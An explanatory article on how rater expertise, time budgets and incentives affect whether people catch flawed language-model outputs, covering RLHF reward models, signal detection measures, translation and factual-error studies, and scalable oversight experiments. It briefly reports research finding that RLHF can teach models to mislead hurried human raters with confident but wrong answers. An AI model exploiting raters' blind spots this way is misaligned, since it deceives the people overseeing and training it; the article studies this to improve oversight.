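# How rater expertise and time limits affect the detection of flawed model outputs

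## What raters are asked to catch, and how detection is measured

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. They use some of these judgments to train a model and others to measure how good it has become. Many raters are crowdworkers, who come from an open online pool and have not passed a test of knowledge in the subject. Others are domain experts, such as physicians who read medical answers or programmers who read code. All raters work within a time budget, the number of minutes the company allows or pays for on each item.

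Raters approve some wrong answers. When this happens in training, the model is rewarded for an answer that only looks right, and later versions may give more answers like it. The obvious remedies are to hire raters who know more or to give them more time, but whether these work, and on which errors, has to be tested.

People no longer supply all of the judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026), a textbook, reports that models now write most of the example answers that developers once bought from people, and also score outputs cheaply. But the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and people still have to write the benchmarks and decide what the correct answers are. Human judgment therefore remains in demand for tasks at the limit of what models can do, where wrong answers are also hardest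 to spot.

### From a rating to a training signal

Raters most often read a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. They may instead give a degree of preference, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, though Lambert notes that developers often reduce these ratings to a simple choice before training. Raters may also judge a single answer as correct or incorrect, give it a score, or mark errors within it, for instance by labeling each step of a math solution correct, neutral or incorrect.

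Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgments into training. The developer first trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. For comparisons, the usual training objective is to make this quantity small, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

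Suppose raters see many pairs in which one answer is sound and the other hides an error in confident prose, and they pick the flawed one 60% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when the logistic function σ of the score difference equals 0.6, which puts flawed answers about 0.41 points ahead (the logarithm of 0.6/0.4). The model then predicts the raters' choices accurately, but no later step rechecks the facts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

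The experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a human with limited time rates it correct, and what the reward model predicts. Much research concerns the errors that can arise between the human rating and the reward model's prediction. Rater expertise and time limits act earlier, by affecting whether the human rating matches the output's actual correctness.

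### Misses and false alarms

A rater who must approve or reject an output can err by approving a flawed one (a miss) or rejecting a sound one (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters approve, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they reject.

The names vary between papers, which can easily mislead readers. In research on approval, "positive" tends to mean "the human said yes", so Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong outputs that people judge correct, which is the miss rate in flaw detection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which studies people who receive recommendations from an AI system, calls accepting correct advice a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice a "false alarm". In flaw detection, that false alarm would be a miss.

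Neither rate is informative alone. For example, a rater who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. Psychologists long ago faced this problem in hearing tests and developed signal detection theory to address it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

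The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Flawed outputs arouse more on average, but the two distributions overlap: some sound answers look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The rater flags an output when suspicion passes a threshold. Write H for the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags (one minus the miss rate) and F for the share of sound outputs that the rater flags (the false alarm rate). Then

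d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound outputs, in standard deviations. At zero the rater cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the two curves cross. A negative c means a readiness to flag, a positive c a readiness to approve. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading. Counting approvals of sound outputs as the hits also reverses the sign of c, but leaves d′ as it was.)

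### Two raters with the same miss rate

Three invented raters each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs.

| Rater | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 10 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ben | 80 | 50 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Carla | 90 | 20 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

Ana and Ben each catch 80 of the 100 flawed outputs. Ana sees what is wrong with the ones she catches, while Ben simply rejects a lot of outputs, including half of the sound ones. If Ben rejected only 10 sound outputs, as Ana does, he would catch about 33 of the flawed ones with the same d′ of 0.84.

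Accuracy distinguishes Ana from Ben but not from Carla. A University of Birmingham handout gives the proportion correct as 0.5 + (H − F)/2 when there are equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, so any two raters with the same difference between H and F get the same score. Yet Carla approves half as many flawed outputs as Ana, which is a large difference for a developer worried about rewarding hidden errors.

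Accuracy is an even more misleading measure of detection when flaws are rare. If only 5 outputs in 100 are flawed, Ana's accuracy is 89.5%, while a rater who approves everything without reading it scores 95%.

This happens with real people too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 participants judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave some participants advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect of the advice. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they accepted a theme, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than in the group without AI.

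A high catch rate can hide a high rate of false rejections. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as checkers of recommendations with planted errors and varied how detailed an account of the work came with each recommendation. The models rejected over 99% of the flawed recommendations at every level of detail, but one model also rejected more of the sound ones as the account grew more detailed, rising from 58% to 96%. Little can be inferred from these results about human raters, because the checkers were models and were always shown the evidence against each error. The study also recorded whether each rejection named the actual error, and 98% of the correct rejections did. Studies of people could well include the same check, since a suspicious rater can reject a flawed answer for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

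A rater comparing two answers has to pick one, so no rejection threshold is involved, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that such tasks measure only sensitivity. Under the theory's assumptions, the chance of picking the sound answer from a pair with one flawed answer is the standard normal cumulative probability at d′/√2. Ana would choose correctly about 93% of the time and Ben about 72%. Ben's readiness to reject, which hid his weakness when he judged single answers, doesn't help him here. However, a rater forced to choose between two flawed answers still picks a winner, and the reward model is trained on that choice like any other.

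d′ is independent of the rater's threshold only if suspicion is normally distributed with equal spread for flawed and sound outputs, which can be tested with graded ratings but not with approve-or-reject data. In a small study, a rater may find all ten planted flaws, which makes H = 1 and z(H) infinite. A common correction adds half an item to the number flagged and one to the number judged, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. When raters differ in sensitivity, c is less reliable than d′. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, the ranking of models by sensitivity held under every method of calculation, while the ranking by criterion held after c was divided by d′.

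### Four reasons for a miss

Suppose a model's medical answer recommends ten times the proper dose of a drug, and a rater approves it. The rater may not know enough to recognize the error. They may have been able to look up the dose, but had only two minutes to check an answer with thirty claims. They may have stopped checking after hours of answers that were all fine. Or they may have had no incentive to check, because the pay is the same either way and nobody will find out.

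*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies the reasons raters miss flaws in a similar way and adds a judgment about which can be fixed. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, though never fully curable. It classes as fundamental both people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks and the fact that they can be misled. Being misled does not seem to need its own category, because a fabricated quotation increases the knowledge or time needed to refute an answer, and a confident tone removes the reason to check it.

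The reasons raters miss flaws matter because they call for different remedies. More time won't help a rater who is paid the same for skimming, and neither more time nor better pay will supply missing knowledge of a subject such as pharmacology. The detection measures help somewhat in telling these reasons apart. Lack of knowledge or time should mostly lower d′, since it makes flawed outputs harder to distinguish from sound ones. The effect of fatigue is less obvious. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in their readiness to flag items, not in their ability to see faults. Incentives can also change the threshold for flagging. In the jury research they cite, more severe penalties made jurors demand more evidence before convicting. But a rater with no incentive to look for flaws may not read the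 output, which would sharply lower d′ as well.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge does not change a rater's threshold. In Benk and Miller's experiment, task knowledge predicted sensitivity but had no significant effect on the criterion. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to a shift caused by the interface. That is a broad conclusion to draw from word puzzles and participants from a general online pool, none of whom had a professional reputation to protect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more knowledgeable raters are automatically stricter.

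The studies and commercial cases that follow vary one or more of the four conditions. If a study replaces crowdworkers with specialists and also gives the specialists more time, the result does not show which change caused it.

### Where gold labels come from

Calculating any of the rates above requires knowing which outputs are flawed. The verdict that a study treats as correct is called the gold label. For code, it often comes from tests. APPS, a collection of programming problems, has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program that passes them all counts as correct even if it would fail on an untested input. For QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, three to five people working without a time limit determined each answer. Wen and colleagues note that verdicts from unhurried experts cost too much for large-scale training or evaluation, which is why hurried ratings are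 used.

For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled 900 model responses in about 90 hours, roughly six minutes each, and a second person verified every label. The team dropped the 3.8% of cases where the verdict was a matter of opinion or the error fell outside their categories. They also avoided tasks that required expert knowledge or very long texts, because annotators found those too difficult to analyse. That was sensible for a benchmark, but the labels are good partly because the hard material was left out.

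The labels were harder to reproduce for the stronger model. When the team tested experts against the labels, the experts found 97% to 100% of the flawed responses by Llama 2 70B, the weaker of the two models, but 82% to 95% of those by GPT-4. There were 35 responses per task and model, so a few verdicts can change these percentages a lot. The difference is in the expected direction, since a stronger model makes fewer obvious errors.

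Planting flaws can avoid this problem because an experimenter who inserts an error knows it is there, whatever the raters think. However, Kamoi and colleagues object that researchers cannot use artificial mistakes to evaluate error detection in realistic settings. The experimenter can also be sure only of the planted errors, and the supposedly sound outputs may contain others.

On the hardest items, labelers lack the same knowledge that raters lack, and their mistakes bias the scores. If both overlook an error, the study counts the rater's approval as correct and the reported miss rate is too low. If only the rater sees the error, the study counts the rater's flag as a false alarm. Suppose 100 outputs are labeled "sound" but 10 are flawed. A specialist flags 9 of those 10 and mistakenly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. Her true false alarm rate is 10%, but the study will report 18%.

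## Crowdworkers and specialists rating the same texts

The simplest way to find out what a rater's knowledge adds is to have crowdworkers and specialists rate the same texts. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for machine translation. It suits the purpose because a translation that changes the meaning is wrong whatever the rater's taste, but can still read well enough that only someone who compares it closely with the original will notice.

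### Machine translation, scored twice

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people rate the output of competing translation systems. In 2020, crowdworkers rated the translations from Chinese into English, while a mix of researchers and translators rated those from English into German. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had professional translators judge ten versions of each text from that competition. People had written three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest. The professionals did not know which were which.

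For the main evaluation, six translators per language pair read whole documents and highlighted up to five errors in each segment (roughly a sentence), giving each error a category and a severity. They used a version of a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Errors add points, so lower scores are better. A major error, meaning a real mistake in translation or grammar, adds 5 points, a minor imperfection 1, a minor punctuation slip 0.1, and a matter of taste nothing. A sentence with one mistranslated verb and two clumsy phrases scores 7, and a segment too garbled to analyze scores 25. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

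A comparison between MQM and the original ratings mixes two changes, because both the raters and the task differ. Freitag and colleagues therefore also collected plain scores from 0 to 6, once from crowdworkers and once from a separate group of six professionals. Here the scale and the screen were the same and the raters differed, though three professionals scored each segment and only one crowdworker did. These are some of the results for English into German. The numbers in brackets are ranks, and all ranks count only the ten versions in the study:

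| Version | WMT 2020 rank | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human P | 10 | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Tohoku (best machine) | 3 | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| Online-A (weakest machine) | 8 | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

Both groups of professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation. The largest change was for Human P, a deliberate paraphrase for which linguists reworded an existing translation as much as they could. The researchers and translators who rated the original competition put it last of the ten versions, the crowdworkers put it fifth, behind two machines, and the professionals put it third. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowdworkers prefer literal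 translations, which are easy to rate. That explains only part of the evidence, because the lowest ranking did not come from the crowdworkers.

In the other direction, Chinese into English, crowdworkers did produce the original ranking. It covers nine of the ten versions in the study and puts a human translation, Human B, last. Professionals ranked Human B second of ten. The original crowdworkers compared the translations with another human translation rather than with the Chinese source, so a good version in different words could look wrong. When other crowdworkers scored the same texts against the source, Human B rose to seventh, and a machine translation system that the professionals ranked seventh came first.

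On the common scale, crowdworkers' scores for German exceeded the professionals' by 0.15 points for the best human translation and by 1.53 for the weakest machine translation system. If the crowdworkers were merely more generous, the gap would be about the same everywhere. Their nearly equal marks for good and bad work suggest that they were also less sensitive to quality. The pattern is weaker for Chinese into English, where the gap was about 0.75 for the human translations and between 0.94 and 1.13 for the machine translations.

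The crowdworkers gave scores without marking errors, so nobody can list the errors they missed, but the professionals' marks offer a clue. For German, machine translations received 3.3 times as many points as the two standard human translations for accuracy errors, such as mistranslated words, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency errors, such as bad grammar. For English, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.1. Ranking the systems by accuracy errors alone gives almost the same order as the full score. A rater who mostly judges whether the text reads well would therefore miss much of what separates the systems and would rate them as the crowdworkers did, close together near the top.

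The gap between crowdworkers' and specialists' ratings may have appeared only as translation systems improved. A reader without much training can sort translations when many of them are visibly broken. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowdsourced ratings used older translation systems, and that their findings may not hold for stronger ones.

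The gold label in this comparison is professional opinion, and professionals disagree. Among the six MQM translators for Chinese into English, the strictest gave 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50, on similar mixes of material. Still, the professionals ranked the human translations first in both languages and with both methods, without knowing which they were. That is hard to explain if their judgments differed from the crowdworkers' only in taste.

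### A cheaper way to mark errors

MQM needs trained annotators and a lot of time. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a simpler protocol. The rater highlights each error and labels it minor or major, without choosing a category, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the highlights still visible. Marking the errors first is meant to make the rater less likely to overlook them in the score.

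The team used both methods to evaluate 12 English-to-German systems and one human translation from the 2023 competition. Translators and bilingual speakers used the new protocol, while annotators with MQM experience used the old one. Each annotator's median time per segment, averaged over annotators, was 34 seconds with the new protocol and 49 with MQM. (Pooling everyone's times gives 29 and 38 seconds.) The MQM annotators also earned twice the hourly wage, so the new protocol cost about a third as much in wages per segment. Judged against the competition's official MQM results, both methods ranked 94.9% of the pairs of systems correctly.

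Results for single items are much worse. To check attention, the team had replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Well-paid annotators with MQM experience marked only 76% of these planted errors. Those using the simpler protocol marked 56%, but they often lowered the score even when they left the error unmarked. They scored the damaged version below the intact one in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM.

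Two groups with MQM experience also marked very different numbers of errors in the same material. The official annotators found 3.37 errors per segment, while the new team found 0.53. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the two groups of annotators. The new team's marks covered only about a third of what the official annotators had marked. Individual annotators were inconsistent too. When the MQM annotators repeated the work two months later, about 30% of the errors they marked overlapped with their own earlier ones.

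The rankings agree well even though the marks agree badly, because a ranking averages over hundreds of segments. If a group overlooks most errors in every system alike, the order of the systems stays the same. Overlooked errors matter more when the ratings are used to train a model, because the reward model learns from individual verdicts, and an error that raters overlook in one answer does not cancel out an error they overlook in another.

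### Confident answers with factual errors

Chatbot answers, unlike translations, have no source text to check them against. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether the tone of an answer changes which errors crowdworkers see. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added a hidden instruction to some of the requests. The four instructions were to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, and to use complex language.

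Crowdworkers on Prolific then marked whether each answer contained each of seven kinds of error. The instructions might change how many errors the models made, so the three authors carefully marked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked, excluding refusals.

| Error | Ordinary: crowd / authors | Cautious: crowd / authors | Assertive: crowd / authors |
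|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4.3 / 20.3 | 7.1 / 12.5 | 2.2 / 24.6 |
| Misrepresents the request | 5.0 / 15.2 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 |
| Repetition | 3.2 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 1.2 / 10.5 |
| Irrelevant material | 6.3 / 10.2 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 3.9 / 5.3 |
| Wrong format | 3.2 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 4.2 | 2.0 / 0.0 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.2 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 1.8 |

The gap for factual errors is 16 points in ordinary answers, 5 in cautious ones and 22 in assertive ones. The percentages give only minimum miss rates, because some of the crowdworkers' marks may have fallen on sound answers. If the authors' marks are right and their sample is typical, crowdworkers caught at most 4.3 of every 20.3 factually wrong answers in the ordinary tone, so they missed at least 79%. On the same assumptions, they missed at least 91% in the assertive tone and at least 43% in the cautious tone.

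The crowdworkers also judged the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the authors found the most factual errors in the assertive answers and the fewest in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A developer who used the crowdworkers' ratings to reduce factual errors would push the model toward the tone that had the most errors. Perceived assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score, although that alone cannot show whether confidence raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident.

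Complex language had less effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at similar rates in complex and simple answers (4.4% and 5.1%), while the authors marked them at rates of 18.6% and 25.0%.

The "experts" were the authors, who knew the hypothesis and could tell which answers sounded confident. Their sample was also small. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the ordinary answers and the four altered styles, each of the authors' percentages rests on about 60 answers, and the 20.3% on about a dozen flawed ones. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is then two answers or so. The gap between crowdworkers and authors is too large for the small sample to explain, but the finding that assertive answers really contained more errors is much less secure.

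The authors had no professional training in the subjects either. They are language model researchers, and the answers dealt with things like making sloe gin. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so in principle they could have found most of what the authors found. The gap may well come from differences in time and care rather than knowledge. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median earnings were above £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the prompt and two answers and make fourteen decisions.

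Inattention is a poor explanation for the errors crowdworkers missed. As a check in the first part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers to different prompts, and crowdworkers rated these below the proper answer over 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, though an answer to the wrong prompt need not be either. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole answer and then find errors to match. If so, a confident tone would hide errors by improving that first impression. This would explain why crowdworkers marked repetition in only 1.2% of the assertive answers while the researchers marked it in 10.5%, even though spotting repetition takes no outside knowledge.

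### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies make it less clear that crowdworkers approve too much. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions for the travel site trivago. After three pilot studies, they recruited 124 crowdworkers, all native English speakers with good approval records, to highlight claims that the description did not support. Each person also got two attention checks with an obvious error, such as an advertisement for a Dubai hotel that described views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

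Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed, although passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. The most common mistake was marking passages that contained no error. Company experts reviewed 60 of the highlighted passages and found no error in 32. Crowdworkers made this mistake more often when the hotel description was long. The researchers suspect that people marked a claim as unsupported when they could not quickly find it in the description, despite advice to use the search function.

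Crowdworkers let wrong claims through in the earlier study but flagged sound ones in this one. Sensitivity was low in both cases because raters did not complete the check, and whether this led to a miss or a false alarm depended on the layout of the task. To check a fact in a how-to guide, a rater has to leave the page, and one who doesn't can judge only whether the answer is plausible. Checking a hotel advertisement means finding the matching line in the description. A rater who gives up has found no match, which feels like evidence of an error.

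Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem, errors in texts labeled error-free, in a collection of news summaries called DeFacto. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, they took 500 summaries that the collection listed as consistent with their articles, asked a language model to propose as many possible errors as it could, and judged the proposals themselves. They found real errors in 128 summaries and could not decide about another 88, which left 284 as sound. Across their whole sample, including summaries already known to be flawed, the number of listed errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

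Of the 500 approved summaries, 128 (about 26%) were flawed. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of flawed summaries that the first annotators caught. The true share of flawed summaries among those approved may be higher, because the reviewers relied on a model's suggestions, and the same paper reports that models tend to overlook statements that are true but absent from the source. The reviewers didn't need specialist knowledge of the news to find the missed errors, only a list of suspicious passages and the patience to check them. Many of the errors were small, such as a first name or a nationality that the article never gave.

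A third study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), covers judgments where the right answer is less clear. It collected 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other, always a human, offered support. Three communication experts and a larger number of crowdworkers rated the replies on 21 measures, and the crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of them. The experts agreed with each other at a median weighted kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median between crowdworkers and experts was 0.33, though the paper's discussion section gives 0.20.

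Crowdworkers and experts disagreed most about replies that sounded kind but were not. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", which experts read as brushing the problem aside. One crowdworker also marked it as dismissive, but others saw it as validating the person's feelings, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the replies that experts called dismissive. No two experts split in that way. Crowdworkers agreed with experts more on whether a reply asked about the other person's experience, which a reader can settle by looking for a question. Their agreement on this was 0.43 on one version of the measure and 0.51 on another, compared with 0.12 on whether the reply dismissed the person's emotions.

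These ratings may not be errors. For six of the measures, the people who had received the support had also rated it, and their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowdworkers' ratings. Even if it did, the experts' ratings are right by the standards of a theory of good support and not by the recipients' own reports, so a developer who hires experts for such a task is choosing to train on the theory's standards over the recipients'.

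Some disagreement comes from the instructions rather than the raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all doctoral students, and 165 crowdworkers classified political texts for tasks taken from 14 published studies. The researchers based the instructions on the descriptions in the articles. The texts were not model outputs, but the result is relevant to any rating task. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the students agreed with each other, and they disagreed among themselves most on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the same three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance).

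### Which errors separate the groups

Across these studies, crowdworkers and specialists differ most on errors in text that reads well, such as mistranslated words in a fluent sentence, false statements in a confident answer, or a dismissive reply in friendly words. To find these errors, a rater has to compare the output with the source text, the facts, the request, or a definition of good support. Crowdworkers often judge the output by how it reads instead.

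The groups differ much less on errors they can see by reading the output or glancing at the prompt. In the assertiveness study, crowdworkers and the researchers themselves were within four points of each other on irrelevant material, wrong format, repetition and self-contradiction in ordinary answers. Some of these errors were rare, so the small gaps don't prove equal skill. The crowdworkers also agreed almost perfectly with one another about whether a model had refused to answer, but clearly less about whether its facts were right.

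This division is only a tendency, as the repetition in assertive answers and the failed Hudson River check show. It also does not establish that crowdworkers do worse because they know less. Translation provides the best evidence for that explanation, because patience cannot make up for a weak grasp of the source language. In the other studies, the better-performing group was more motivated, had help, or took more care, and any of these could have produced the gap. Specialists also miss some kinds of flaws, even in their own field.

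### Why more raters do not fix a shared blind spot

Crowdworkers are cheap, so a natural response is to hire several per item and average. Whether this works depends on why they err. Suppose that raters overrate a certain kind of output by an average amount b, and that individual scores scatter around that average with standard deviation s. If n raters score independently, the expected squared error of their mean is

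b² + s²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With b = 1.5 and s = 1, the typical error is 1.80 points for one rater and 1.51 for twenty-five, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 1.5. For example, the crowdworkers' score for the weakest German system in the 2020 competition was an average over about 1,400 segments, which left very little random error, but it was still 1.53 points above the professionals' score.

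The effect is stranger when raters approve or reject each answer and the majority decides. In a hypothetical set of 200 flawed answers, 100 contain a plain error that each rater has a 70% chance of catching. In the other 100, a confident tone makes the error harder to spot, and the chance is 20%. Raters decide independently.

| Raters per answer | Plain errors caught by the majority | Disguised errors caught by the majority |
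|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 20 |
| 5 | 84 | 6 |
| 15 | 95 | 0 |

Going from one rater to five leaves the total at about 90, and fifteen raters raise it only to 95, but the mix shifts from disguised errors toward plain ones. A majority vote more reliably catches the errors that most raters notice, but it overrules the few raters who notice the others. A model trained on the votes of fifteen raters would get a more consistent penalty for plain errors and no penalty for disguised ones.

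Hosking and colleagues used this kind of vote in the first part of their study, taking the most common of four verdicts per answer, and used a similar set-up for the test of tone. Some of the factual errors missing from the crowdworkers' totals may therefore have been noticed by one rater who was outvoted. In the empathy study, averaging the crowdworkers' ratings (typically three per conversation) still left them below the level at which experts agreed with each other. Freelancers with an hour of training rated one of the four sets of conversations, and they also fell short of that level.

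Raters who share a blind spot can agree with each other and still miss a flaw. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the underlying research found the usual three to five raters per item too few and recommends at least ten. The recommendation is meant to make results reproducible, so that a second team would get the same ones. But reproducible results can still be wrong if, for example, all the raters trust a confident tone.

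If a single flag is enough to reject an answer, the five raters from the example catch 67 of the 100 disguised errors instead of 6. But this rule also rejects more sound answers. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, the five together flag 41% of them. A developer could send every flagged answer to a specialist, but the specialist would then spend much of the time reading sound answers.

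## Non-experts with the web and plenty of time

Crowdworkers may miss some flaws because they lack time rather than knowledge. If so, a developer could keep non-specialist raters, give them a search engine and pay them to spend longer on each item. Whether that works depends on how well web research can substitute for expertise.

### Graduate-level questions and a search engine

GPQA, which David Rein and seven colleagues published in 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, reports in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts with PhD-level training answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web.

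Each question has four options, so blind guessing would give 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

This comes to 53% for the experts and 12% for the non-experts. A sample question on Vals AI's results page, *GPQA Diamond*, suggests why searching helped so little. It asks how far apart the energies of two short-lived quantum states must be to be distinguishable. Searching for the key terms leads to the uncertainty principle, but the reader still has to see that it applies and work out which of the two lifetimes sets the limit.

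The 34% score does not show how much the web helped, since that would require a comparison with similar people working without it. Rein and colleagues also set out to write questions that searching could not answer, so the result is weak evidence about plain facts, such as a drug dose, which a patient rater can look up. The participants also answered questions themselves rather than checking a model's answers. A rater checking an answer can look up specific claims in its explanation, but the explanation can also make a wrong conclusion more convincing.

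Language models have since passed both groups. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* also calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The 96.3% isn't comparable with the experts' 65%, however, even though Artificial Analysis gives both for Diamond. According to Vals AI, Diamond contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. By that rule, those experts would score 100% and the non-experts at most 33%, so the 65% and 34% must describe a broader set of questions.

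At a score of 96.3%, about seven of the model's 198 answers are wrong. Suppose a non-expert rater works out each answer independently and rejects the model's answer whenever the two differ. A rater no better than the original non-experts would reject at least 127 of the 191 correct answers to catch at most seven wrong ones.

### People who question a chatbot

Raters can question a model about its answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether this lets non-experts do better than either they or the model could alone. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors. To study it with the models of the time, the team looked for tasks on which a model did better than typical participants but worse than experts.

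The study used two question-answering tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could not search the web, but they could question a chat assistant and restart the conversation as they liked. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

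| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates; QuALITY without a time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points, using only conversation. According to their notes, on MMLU they asked the assistant for separate facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. Participants answered the unassisted questions last, so any benefit from practice would have made the assistant seem less helpful. They saw the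 correct answer after each question, but improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

Bowman and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge its weaknesses. They excluded the best participant in each group, who scored 84% and 89% unaided, because they did not need the model's help, but this also made it harder to observe cases in which the assistant was useless. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident, a problem that RLHF can worsen. When the group's vote on an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

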